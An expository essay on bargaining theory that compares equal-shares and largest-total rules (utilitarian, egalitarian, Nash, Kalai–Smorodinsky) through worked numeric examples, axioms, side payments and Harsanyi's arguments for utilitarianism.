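# Equal Shares or the Largest Total: Fairness and Utility Maximisation in Bargaining and Cooperation

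## Bargaining problems and the conflict between equal shares and the largest total

Two parties who can gain by cooperating can usually choose from more than one agreement, and the agreements differ in how much each party gets. Examples include an employer and a union settling wages, two states negotiating a trade treaty, and two siblings deciding what to do with an inherited house. Sometimes the agreement that gives both sides equal shares also produces the largest total, and the choice is easy. When it doesn't, somebody has to decide how much of the total is worth giving up for equality.

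A small case shows the difficulty. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) offered pairs of laboratory subjects two contracts. Contract A gives each party 50 points, written (50, 50). Contract B gives 40 points to party 1 and 120 to party 2, written (40, 120). If the pair fails to agree, both get nothing, written (0, 0). At the experiment's exchange rate of 20 points to the pound, A is worth £2.50 to each party, while B is worth £2 to party 1 and £6 to party 2.

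A is equal. B has the larger total, 160 points against 100. Both beat walking away, for both parties.

### Basic terms

The numbers in brackets are payoffs: what a party gets from an outcome, in money or points. The total payoff is their sum. (Many economics papers call maximising that sum "efficiency", which causes no end of confusion with the Pareto kind of efficiency described below.)

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one where two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. It is a problem because they rank those ways differently. The pair above is a simple example, since party 1 does better under A and party 2 does better under B.

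The disagreement point, (0, 0), is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everybody's consent, but any one party can cause disagreement alone. So the disagreement point limits what anyone can ask for. If party 1 could get 45 points elsewhere, B would be worse for party 1 than leaving, and A would be the only deal both would sign.

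An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Party 1 loses 10 points in a move from A to B, and party 2 loses 70 in a move from B to A, so both contracts are Pareto-efficient. The advice to avoid waste therefore does not help the parties choose between them. It would help if B were (60, 120), a variant that Galeotti and colleagues also used, because both parties would then get less from A, (50, 50). The contract with the largest total is always Pareto-efficient, but contracts with smaller totals, such as A, can be too.

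The Pareto test often can't rank two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that this happens with most public policies, because they hurt some group. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed extending the test to count a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers. The move from A to B qualifies, since party 2 could hand over 10 points and still be 60 ahead. But the extension is flawed. If party 2 does hand over the points, both parties are at least as well off as before, so the ordinary Pareto test was enough. Otherwise, party 1 is left 10 points worse off.

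Suppose the parties could sign B and party 2 then actually transferred 40 points to party 1. They would end at (80, 80), an equal split of the largest total. Economists call such a transfer a side payment, and wherever side payments are cheap and enforceable, the conflict between equality and the total largely disappears. In Nash's own example with money, the bargainers pick the exchange of goods with the largest combined gain, then use cash to even out the profits.

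The conflict between equal shares and the largest total depends on some obstacle to transfers. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate one with two siblings who inherit two indivisible objects and both prefer the same one. Neither has the cash to compensate the other. They can take one object each, which is unequal, or sell both and split the proceeds, which may be small.

A welfare function is a formula that turns the payoffs of all parties into a single score, which can be used to rank the possible agreements. Adding the payoffs ranks B first, while counting only the smaller payoff ranks A first, by 50 to 40.

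Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, name two properties of welfare functions that hardly anyone disputes. The top-scoring outcome should be Pareto-efficient, and the score should not change when the parties swap places (impartiality). In their example of a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11), both outcomes are Pareto-efficient. But an impartial function gives (15, 10) the same score as (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both parties, so no impartial function that respects Pareto efficiency would pick (1, 11).

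The same swap shows that impartiality leaves the choice between A and B open. Swapping the payoffs in A still gives (50, 50), which is neither better for both parties than (40, 120) nor worse for both.

A symmetric menu would have resolved the conflict. If the only two contracts were (40, 120) and (120, 40), tossing a fair coin would give each party 80 points on average, with equal prospects and the full total of 160. The original pair has no mirror-image contract that favours Party 1, which is why two reasonable, impartial formulas can lead to different choices.

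### Equal money, equal utility and reward for contribution

So far "equal" has meant equal points, which is not the same as equal benefit. Utility is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome, and a poor party may value a pound far more than a rich party does.

Suppose each point matters three times as much to party 1 as to party 2. In utility, contract A then gives (150, 50) and contract B gives (120, 120). A still splits the money equally, but B gives the parties equal utility and has the larger total utility. If a point matters more than seven times as much to party 1, A has the larger total utility.

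Nash's theory does not supply the factor of three or seven. In his framework, utility numbers express a person's preferences, and multiplying them all by a positive constant expresses the same preferences equally well. He sets each party's utility to zero at the disagreement point, but this does not fix the scale. Adding one person's utility to another's, or calling the two equal, therefore needs a further judgement about how the scales compare. Adding pounds needs no such judgement, which is one reason experiments report results in money. Nash allows money to stand in for utility when a person's utility rises roughly in a straight line over the sums involved, which seems reasonable for a few pounds.

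It is less reasonable if people care about each other's payoffs, as Galeotti and colleagues stress. They consider people who give some weight to the other party's earnings. If party 1 puts a weight of more than one eighth on party 2's points and the rest on their own, party 1 prefers B to A, and if party 2 also prefers B, there is nothing left to bargain over. They also consider inequity-averse people, who give up payoff to reduce differences. Under B, party 1 gets 80 points less than party 2. If party 1 subtracts half of that shortfall from their own points, B is worth 40 − 40 = 0 to them, no better than walking away. The same two contracts can therefore lead to a real conflict, easy agreement or a near-breakdown, depending on how the parties feel about each other's payoffs.

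Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, pulled equal goods and equal benefit apart with fruit. They asked 146 young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for its "vitamin F". Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's gets 20 from either. Respondents chose from five divisions (the vitamin figures follow from the numbers in the question):

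| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's vitamin (mg) | Smith's vitamin (mg) | Total (mg) | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 240 | 840 | 4% |
| 4 grapefruit | 8 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 400 | 400 | 800 | 82% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 360 | 960 | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 320 | 1,120 | 7% |
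| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 240 | 1,440 | 3% |

Hardly anyone wanted to divide the fruit equally, which would leave Jones with six useless avocados. The great majority wanted to divide the vitamin equally, even though that division has the smallest total on the list.

Respondents' support for equalising utility depended on what the numbers stood for. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave another 102 respondents the same arithmetic but presented it as a matter of taste. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.20 a pound for either. This time 6% chose the division that equalised the benefit and 47% chose the one with the largest total. This difference is awkward for the standard theory of bargaining, in which, as Kıbrıs explains, two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and disagreement point count as the same problem.

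Another idea is often called equity. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* quotes the sociologist George Homans's 1961 version, in which justice holds when the ratio of two people's rewards equals the ratio of their standing on whatever measure is relevant. If that measure is contribution, people who contribute more should receive more. The rule therefore can't be applied to the two contracts until we know how much each party contributed. It selects A if they contributed equally, and B if party 2 did three quarters of the work, because B's rewards of 40 and 120 are in a ratio of one to three.

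Equity in this sense depends on who earned the gains, so it can favour either contract and is separate from the conflict between equality and the total. It does make people's choices harder to interpret, because someone who picks B may be rewarding effort and be indifferent to the sum of 160. Yaari and Bar-Hillel list contribution as a separate ground for unequal shares and exclude it from their fruit problems, where neither recipient has a prior claim. Contracts A and B, stated on their own, also leave it out.

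### Judging for others and bargaining for oneself

According to Kıbrıs, a rule for dividing gains can be read either as a description of what bargainers will agree to or as advice of the kind an arbitrator gives. An arbitrator has no points at stake, but the parties do. Party 1 gains 10 points if its argument that equal shares are fair succeeds, and party 2 gains 70 if its argument for the largest total does. An observer therefore learns much more from a party who argues for the contract that gives them fewer points.

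Some evidence suggests that impartial judges and bargainers favour different divisions. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, studied cases where the parties' claims add up to more than there is to share. In a survey of impartial judgements, division in proportion to the claims was the most attractive rule. Bargainers with real money at stake reached agreements closer to a rule that gives everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim. Entitlement still shaped their opening offers, their concessions and the length of the bargaining, and Gächter and Riedl describe it as a "moral property right".

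Being watched matters as well. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* reports a 1995 experiment by Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan with $10 to divide. Offers averaged $3.54 when responders did not know the size of the sum, and $4.67 when a third party was going to label the offers fair or unfair. Pillutla and Murnighan concluded that people made equal offers when it paid them to look fair. (The sum in such games is fixed, so they cannot show how anyone trades equality against the total. The encyclopedia also cautions that treating a 50/50 split as the fair one is itself open to dispute.)

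The gap seems to come more from the stakes than from the role. Yaari and Bar-Hillel used a milder version of the fruit problem, in which Smith's body got 50 milligrams from each fruit. They asked some respondents to divide the fruit themselves and others to predict how Jones and Smith would divide it if both were committed to a just division. The answers hardly differed. But Jones and Smith were imaginary and assumed to be honest, and the answers didn't affect how much fruit anyone actually received.

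### Three questions about the two contracts

Which contract the parties should choose is a moral question. Answering it requires arguments about whether a gain of 70 to one person can justify a loss of 10 to another, and whether it matters that the person who loses also ends up with less than the other.

Suppose party 1 sincerely believes that a deal should make the smaller share as large as possible, and party 2 sincerely believes that it should make the total as large as possible. Both want a deal, but they may still end at (0, 0). Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that the parties all want to cooperate but use different welfare functions to choose the agreement. They are concerned with AI systems that separate companies train to negotiate and then deploy without agreeing on a common standard. Even someone who is certain which rule is right may still not know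 the consequences of parties following different rules.

The third question is why people favour one rule over the other. One possible answer is that a lasting moral disposition inclines some people to equality and others to the total. If so, the same person would have to lean the same way across situations, including those where doing so would lose them money. Self-interest is a rival explanation, which predicts that people will favour equality when they are party 1 but not when they are party 2. Context is another. When the problem described tastes instead of needs, the share of respondents choosing the equal-benefit division fell from 82% to 6%. The two versions went to different groups, so some individuals could still be reliably more egalitarian than others within each setting. Testing this requires following the same people from one problem to the next.

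## Four rules for choosing an agreement, worked through on one example

Adding the payoffs favours contract B, (40, 120), over contract A, (50, 50), while counting only the smaller payoff favours A. Bargaining theorists commonly use two other rules, and both choose B. The first multiplies the parties' gains, which gives 40 × 120 = 4,800 for B and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for A. The second compares what each party gets with the most it could have got. The lowest share is about 42% under A, where party 2 gets 50 out of a possible 120, and 80% under B, where party 1 gets 40 out of a possible 50.

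If there are only two contracts to choose from, some of the four rules must pick the same one, so it takes a longer list to show how all four differ.

### The menu

Suppose the parties can choose among the deals (0, 144), (30, 120) and (90, 0), and get (0, 0) if they don't agree. The numbers are utilities this time. The parties can also agree to a lottery. A fair coin toss between (30, 120) and (90, 0) gives each of them 60 on average, so it counts as the agreement (60, 60). Different odds give the other points on the straight line between those two deals. Kıbrıs explains that the standard theory allows such lotteries and assumes that each party values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes.

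The Pareto-efficient agreements then form a frontier made of two straight lines. Write x for party 1's payoff and y for party 2's:

- From (0, 144) to (30, 120), y = 144 − 0.8x. Each point that party 1 gains costs party 2 only 0.8 points.
- From (30, 120) to (90, 0), y = 180 − 2x. Each point that party 1 gains costs party 2 two points.

### Four formulas, four answers

**The utilitarian rule** maximises the sum of utilities, x + y. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham. On the first line the sum is 144 + 0.2x, which rises with x, and on the second it is 180 − x, which falls. The sum is therefore largest at the corner, (30, 120), where it is 150.

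This formula doesn't include the disagreement point. If party 1 could get 40 elsewhere, the largest sum would still be at (30, 120), and party 1 would reject that agreement. Kıbrıs mentions that the rule can be restricted to agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. It would then choose (40, 100), with a total of 140.

**The egalitarian rule** maximises the smaller of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, x − d₁ and y − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), the usual reference, covers a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian rule is the one with a ratio of one to one. Here party 1 has the smaller gain until x reaches 60, where 180 − 2x = x. The rule therefore selects (60, 60), for a total of 120.

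*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) later extended the idea to larger groups, in which the members of a coalition should receive equal compensation for cooperating in it.

Requiring exactly equal gains can be wasteful. Suppose party 1 can get at most 50, whatever party 2 gets, and party 2 can get up to 120. Equal gains would mean (50, 50), although (50, 120) would leave party 1 no worse off. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by applying the egalitarian formula only to Pareto-efficient outcomes. On the sloping frontier above, the two versions pick the same outcome.

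**The Nash solution** maximises the product of the gains, (x − d₁)(y − d₂). On the first line, the product x(144 − 0.8x) rises up to the corner, where it is 30 × 120 = 3,600. On the second line, the product is x(180 − 2x), which peaks at x = 45. The solution is therefore (45, 90), with a product of 4,050 and a total of 135.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so it is the point where a small change raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At (45, 90), giving party 1 one more point raises its gain by 2.2%, and the two points party 2 loses lower its gain by 2.2%. At (30, 120), the same move would raise party 1's gain by 3.3% and lower party 2's by 1.7%, so the product would go up.

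**The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), though Kıbrıs also credits Howard Raiffa's work from 1953. It uses each party's best possible payoff, here b₁ = 90 for party 1 and b₂ = 144 for party 2. The rule maximises the smaller of the two fractions (x − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) and (y − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂). On this frontier that makes them equal, so x/90 = y/144, or y = 1.6x. Setting 180 − 2x = 1.6x gives x = 50, so the solution is (50, 80). Each party gets five ninths of its best payoff, and the total is 130.

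| Rule | Agreement | Total | Gap between the parties | Chance of (30, 120) in a lottery against (90, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (30, 120) | 150 | 90 | certain |
| Nash | (45, 90) | 135 | 45 | 3/4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (50, 80) | 130 | 30 | 2/3 |
| Egalitarian | (60, 60) | 120 | 0 | 1/2 |

The lotteries in the last column matter to anyone who wants the parties to end up equal. If (60, 60) is only available as a coin toss, the parties have equal prospects beforehand but end up at either (30, 120) or (90, 0). Without lotteries, only the original three deals remain, and all four rules choose (30, 120), because each of the other two leaves somebody with nothing.

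### What happens when the units change

Now divide party 2's utility numbers by three, which changes nobody's preferences. The three deals become (0, 48), (30, 40) and (90, 0).

Their totals are 48, 70 and 90, so the utilitarian answer jumps to (90, 0). Party 2 had 120 and now has nothing.

The second line of the frontier becomes y = 60 − 2x/3. Equal gains require 60 − 2x/3 = x, which gives (36, 36), or (36, 108) in the old units. So the egalitarian answer has moved too, in party 2's favour. Shrinking party 2's numbers makes its losses count for less in the sum, but it also makes party 2 look worse off, so the egalitarian rule gives it more.

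In the old units, the other two answers are still (45, 90) and (50, 80). Every product of gains is now a third of its old value, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Party 2's payoff and its best possible payoff are also a third of their old values, so the fraction of its best payoff that it receives is unchanged.

The utilitarian and egalitarian answers change because both rules depend on how the two utility scales compare, which the parties' preferences do not determine. Ranking (30, 120) above (90, 0) means judging that party 2's 120 points outweigh the extra 60 for party 1. Calling (60, 60) equal means judging that 60 points benefit both parties equally. Rachmilevitch compares adding such numbers to adding "apples to oranges" and sees no more reason to equalise them than to add them.

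On this menu, the utilitarian rule picks (30, 120) if one of party 2's points is worth between 0.5 and 1.25 of party 1's. Below 0.5 the answer jumps to (90, 0), and above 1.25 to (0, 144). A rough idea of how the parties' benefits compare may therefore be enough for a utilitarian arbitrator, provided the case isn't close to one of these thresholds. The egalitarian answer never jumps, but it shifts a little with every change in the exchange rate between the parties' points.

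The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid the problem of choosing units, but they also ignore real differences in how much is at stake. If we somehow learned that party 2 gets only a third as much benefit from each deal as the original numbers implied, both solutions would still give the same deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this trade-off when they consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as parties bargaining over what the person should do. Theories seem even harder to compare on a common scale than people, so the Nash solution is attractive. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also want the answer to depend on how much each theory has at stake, and they note the tension between these two aims. They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach does worse overall than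 at least one version of maximising an expected sum.

Rachmilevitch suggests that the insensitivity can be read as a virtue. On this reading, if two people are dividing a pie, the size of my slice shouldn't depend on how intensely you want yours, and it would be unfair for someone to get less merely because their willingness to pay is low. I suspect outcomes like (90, 0) make this reading appealing, although a utilitarian would say that if the rescaled numbers were comparable, party 1 would have had much more to gain.

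The unit-free rules still leave some judgement about how much each party counts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results. On the menu above, a weight of one third for party 1 and two thirds for party 2 gives (30, 120), the utilitarian answer. Reversing the weights gives (60, 60), the egalitarian answer. Kıbrıs describes the weights as bargaining power, and making them equal is also a choice.

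Kıbrıs notes that a suitably weighted sum of utilities can also pass the rescaling test. One way is to divide each party's payoff by its best possible payoff before adding. On this menu, (30, 120) then scores 30/90 + 120/144 = 1.17, against 1 for either extreme deal, and it keeps that score in any units. This version still compares people, though, because it assumes that each party's best outcome is worth the same.

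Attitudes to risk still affect all four rules, because they change the shape of a utility function as well as its units. Kıbrıs works through a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. If the EU's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both set the tariff at one half. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the Nash solution sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets it at 0.38. The candidate wants a high tariff, so it gets a worse deal because it dislikes risk. The egalitarian rule also gives 0.38, and the utilitarian rule gives 0.25. Under the Nash solution in this example, each side therefore does best to act as if it didn't mind risk, whatever the other side does.

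### The axioms that separate the rules

In this literature, an axiom is a property that a bargaining rule should have. Nash proposed four. The agreement should be Pareto-efficient, and it should treat the parties alike when the menu is symmetric. It should not depend on the units of utility, a property called scale invariance. The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that if the parties lose some options but the agreement they would have chosen is still available, they should still choose it.

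Only the Nash solution satisfies all four, and the proof is short enough to run on the example:

1. Measure party 1's utility in units of 45 and party 2's in units of 90, so that (45, 90) becomes (1, 1). The three deals become (0, 1.6), (0.67, 1.33) and (2, 0), and no agreement has a total above 2.
2. Imagine a larger menu with every pair of non-negative payoffs whose total is at most 2. It is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto efficiency together require (1, 1).
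3. The actual menu is this larger menu with some options missing. Since (1, 1) is still there, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the parties to choose it again.
4. Scale invariance allows the translation back to the original units, which gives (45, 90).

Step 3 carries most of the weight. Nash's defence is that two rational people who consider an agreement fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other agreements, and the promise shouldn't change their minds. (Real bargainers don't always behave this way, as the experiments of Galeotti and colleagues found.)

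The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the axiom. Suppose a regulation caps party 2's payoff at 120. The cap removes only agreements that none of the four rules chose, and the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian answers stay the same. But party 2's best payoff drops from 144 to 120, so equal fractions now require y = 1.33x, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky answer moves from (50, 80) to (54, 72).

One could call this a defect, because nobody was going to sign a deal worth more than 120 to party 2 anyway. The reply is that the missing deals were evidence of how much party 2 was giving up. Accepting 80 is a sacrifice of 64 when party 2's best deal is worth 144, but only 40 when it is worth 120, so party 1 can reasonably ask for more in the second case.

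Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. A weak form of monotonicity is enough for their result. It requires that if new options appear and neither party's best payoff changes, neither party ends up with less. Suppose the parties discover a new deal, (80, 80). The frontier now runs straight from (0, 144) to (80, 80) and then down to (90, 0), and the best payoffs are still 90 and 144.

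| Rule | Before the discovery | After the discovery | Change for party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (30, 120) | (80, 80) | −40 |
| Nash | (45, 90) | (80, 80) | −10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (50, 80) | (60, 96) | +16 |
| Egalitarian | (60, 60) | (80, 80) | +20 |

Under the utilitarian rule or the Nash solution, party 2 loses from the discovery and has a reason to keep quiet about it. This is a practical argument for monotonicity when the parties have to find the options themselves. But the new deal has both the largest total and equal payoffs, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead selects a deal with a total of 156 and payoffs that differ by 36.

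A stronger form of monotonicity requires that nobody lose when more agreements become possible, even if somebody's best possible payoff rises. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian one satisfies it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails in the regulation example, where lifting the cap only adds options but reduces party 1's payoff from 54 to 50.

| Rule | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonicity, best payoffs unchanged | Monotonicity, any larger menu |
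|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no | no |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes | no |

No bargaining rule can satisfy Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity together. The first four leave only the Nash solution, which isn't monotonic. Keeping both independence and monotonicity therefore requires comparing utilities between people, as the egalitarian rule does. John Harsanyi's case for maximising the sum of utilities and John Rawls's case for favouring the worst-off rest on moral grounds that these axioms don't supply.

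Models of how selfish people would haggle also support the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 result by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky about two players who take turns proposing a division until one accepts. As the players become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. This is a reason to expect equally placed, rational bargainers to agree on (45, 90), but it doesn't show whether that division is fair.

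### Rules as compromises

The Nash answer lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones in the example, and Rachmilevitch reports a theorem showing that this is not a coincidence. Suppose a rule for two parties doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and its answer doesn't jump when the set of possible agreements changes slightly. If the rule also always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs, it must be the Nash solution.

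The Kalai–Smorodinsky answer, (50, 80), also lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian answers in the original units. But if we count each of party 1's points as 1.75 points, the utilitarian answer, converted back to the original units, is still (30, 120), while the egalitarian one becomes (48, 84). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives party 2 only 80, which is now less than either of those rules gives it. The Nash solution gives party 2 90, which is still between them.

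The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reliably compromises between two ideas of equality. The egalitarian rule equalises gains, which gives (60, 60) in the example. Rachmilevitch also discusses an equal-loss rule, under which both parties fall equally far short of their best payoffs. Here that gives (42, 96), with each party 48 points short. Someone who wants equality could defend either outcome, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, (50, 80), lies between them. Rachmilevitch proves that, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only unit-free rule that always guarantees each party at least the smaller of its equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs.

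A later paper, *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argues that the Nash compromise tends to be closer to the largest total than to equal shares. This doesn't hold for every menu. In this example, (45, 90) is exactly halfway between the largest total, (30, 120), and equal shares, (60, 60).

*Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives another rule from five familiar axioms. One of them, midpoint domination, requires each party to do at least as well as it would from a coin toss over who gets their favourite deal. In this example, the coin toss is worth (45, 72). The utilitarian rule fails because party 1 gets only 30, and the egalitarian rule fails because party 2 gets only 60. The new rule starts from (45, 72) and splits the remaining gains equally, adding 6 points each to reach (51, 78).

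### Side payments

Side payments reduce all of these disagreements, as they did for contracts A and B. Suppose the points are money, each party values every extra pound equally, and transfers are free. If the parties sign (30, 120) and party 2 pays 45 points to party 1, they end at (75, 75).

Both parties prefer this to (60, 60). With transfers, the frontier is a straight line on which every agreement totals 150, so any agreement with a smaller total is wasteful. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose (75, 75). The utilitarian rule accepts it too, along with every other division of the 150. Party 2 might still object, since it had 120 before paying. Side payments therefore do more to settle which deal to sign than how to divide the proceeds.

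"Equally" here means equal gains over the disagreement point. If party 1 could get 10 elsewhere, the parties would split the remaining 140 equally and end at (80, 70).

In an extreme case from the essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If Bob can't pay Alice, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, because neither depends on the size of the stakes. Alice gets 50 cents from tokens that would have brought Bob $500 million. If Bob can pay her, he takes all the tokens, exchanges them for $1 billion, and gives her half.

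One reader objected that this split gives no weight to Bob's far better exchange rate. The reply was that the billion exists only if both agree, so both are equally necessary, though Bob should first recover anything he had spent to get that rate. Another reader doubted that anyone can compare utilities, because they are private. The essay's answer is that offers and bids reveal how much people value things. They do reveal willingness to pay, but that is a poor guide to benefit when one party is much richer than the other.

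The remedy also depends on whether Party 2 has enough cash. If it can raise only 20 points, the parties can reach (50, 100) but not (75, 75). Both would still do better than under the Nash agreement without payments, (45, 90).

Transfers may also lose value, for instance through fees or taxes. If a third of every payment disappears, party 2 can give up 54 points and party 1 will receive 36, which takes them from (30, 120) to (66, 66). The total of 132 is still better than the 120 from a coin toss. Once half of each payment disappears, party 2 gives up two points for every point party 1 receives, which is the same rate as the lottery, so the payments no longer help.

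Indivisible goods cause a different problem, as with the two siblings and their inheritance. Suppose party 2 has no money but owns a painting worth 60 points to either party. Giving it to party 1 changes (30, 120) to (90, 60), which reverses the inequality. A draw that gives party 1 a three-in-four chance of the painting would bring each party's expected total to 75, if both honour the result.

Somebody also has to enforce the payment. If party 1 signs (30, 120) on a promise of 45 points and party 2 refuses to pay, party 1 is left with 30, half of what it would have received under the egalitarian agreement. If party 2 pays first, party 1 can take the money and refuse to sign. Without a court, a trusted third party to hold the money, or a future relationship that both want to protect, party 1 may reasonably insist on (60, 60) even though both would prefer (75, 75).

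## The moral arguments for equal shares and for the largest total

Contract A gives each party 50 points, while contract B gives party 1 40 points and party 2 120. If party 2 can't compensate party 1, anyone who recommends B over A must justify the 10-point loss to party 1. A common justification is that party 1 would have chosen B before anyone knew which party they would be.

### Choosing before anyone knows their place

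Suppose two people must pick a contract before a coin toss decides which of them becomes party 1. Contract A is worth 50 points to each of them. Contract B is worth 40 or 120 with equal chances, an average of 80. If both people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average, both choose B. Because the two positions are equally likely, the average is always half the total, so people who choose this way are following the total rule.

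They can also be fairly cautious and still choose B. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their points, so that every doubling counts the same, values the gamble on B as highly as a sure 69 points. If B gave (20, 120) instead, its average would still be 70, but the same person would value it at only 49 points and choose A.

The argument weakens once people know their places. If a coin really was tossed, party 1 had a chance of 120 points and accepted the risk. A worker whose employer proposes something like B can reply that nobody tossed a coin. Perhaps the worker would have accepted the gamble, but that doesn't bind them, just as an insurance agent can't bill me for fire insurance I might have bought last year if the agent had called.

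Repetition helps only if the places rotate. Over ten rounds, A gives each person 500 points. If a new toss assigns the places in every round, B gives each person 800 on average, and a given person has about a 1% chance of being party 2 at most once and so ending up with less than 500. If the same person is party 1 every time, B gives that person 400 and the other 1,200. A risk-neutral person choosing before the places are assigned is indifferent between these two arrangements, since both have an expected value of 800, but the difference matters to the person who is party 1 in all ten rounds.

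Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, answers the worker that the toss is hypothetical. He imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, and the man makes a moral judgement only if he chooses as though he had the same chance of taking any person's place, from the best-off to the worst-off. An expected-utility maximiser in that position picks the arrangement with the highest average utility.

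This imaginary chooser, the impartial observer, takes on each person's tastes along with their circumstances, so someone judging a fish-heavy menu for a student dormitory has to go by how much the students like fish. The argument therefore depends on comparing utilities between people, which Harsanyi thinks everyone does daily, for instance when deciding which friend needs their time more. The argument supports B from an impartial standpoint, but it gives a selfish party 1 no motive to accept that verdict.

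### Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

Harsanyi's other main argument does without the imaginary change of places. It appeared in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct it from three premises:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, the averaging rule already used to value lotteries.
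- The moral evaluation of prospects follows the same theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. (This is the Pareto principle applied before anyone knows how the risks turn out.)

The conclusion is that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this using an example with fruit, but the proof also works with the two-party contracts. Here the contracts' points are utilities, and M(x, y) is the moral value of an outcome, with M(0, 0) = 0.

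1. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (40, 120) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (40, 0) on heads and (0, 120) on tails.
2. Party 1 has an even chance of 40 in both tosses, and party 2 has an even chance of 120 in both. Neither party has a reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good.
3. The moral score of a toss is the average of its two outcomes. Setting the averages equal gives M(40, 120) = M(40, 0) + M(0, 120).
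4. When party 2 gets nothing either way, only party 1's prospects matter, so M(40, 0) must be party 1's utility times some constant, 40w₁. By the same reasoning, M(0, 120) = 120w₂.

So M(40, 120) = 40w₁ + 120w₂. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points to a mistake in Harsanyi's own proof, which sound proofs by other authors have since replaced. The version above also assumes that outcomes like (40, 0) are possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is enough that we can imagine them.

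An egalitarian should reject step 2. If the payoffs are 50 each, the first toss ends in (50, 50) or (0, 0), so the parties are equal whatever happens. The second ends in (50, 0) or (0, 50), so they are never equal. Each person's prospects are the same in both, but someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first toss. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise. One of the theorem's premises therefore already excludes the view that equality has value in itself, so the theorem is not a neutral proof against that view.

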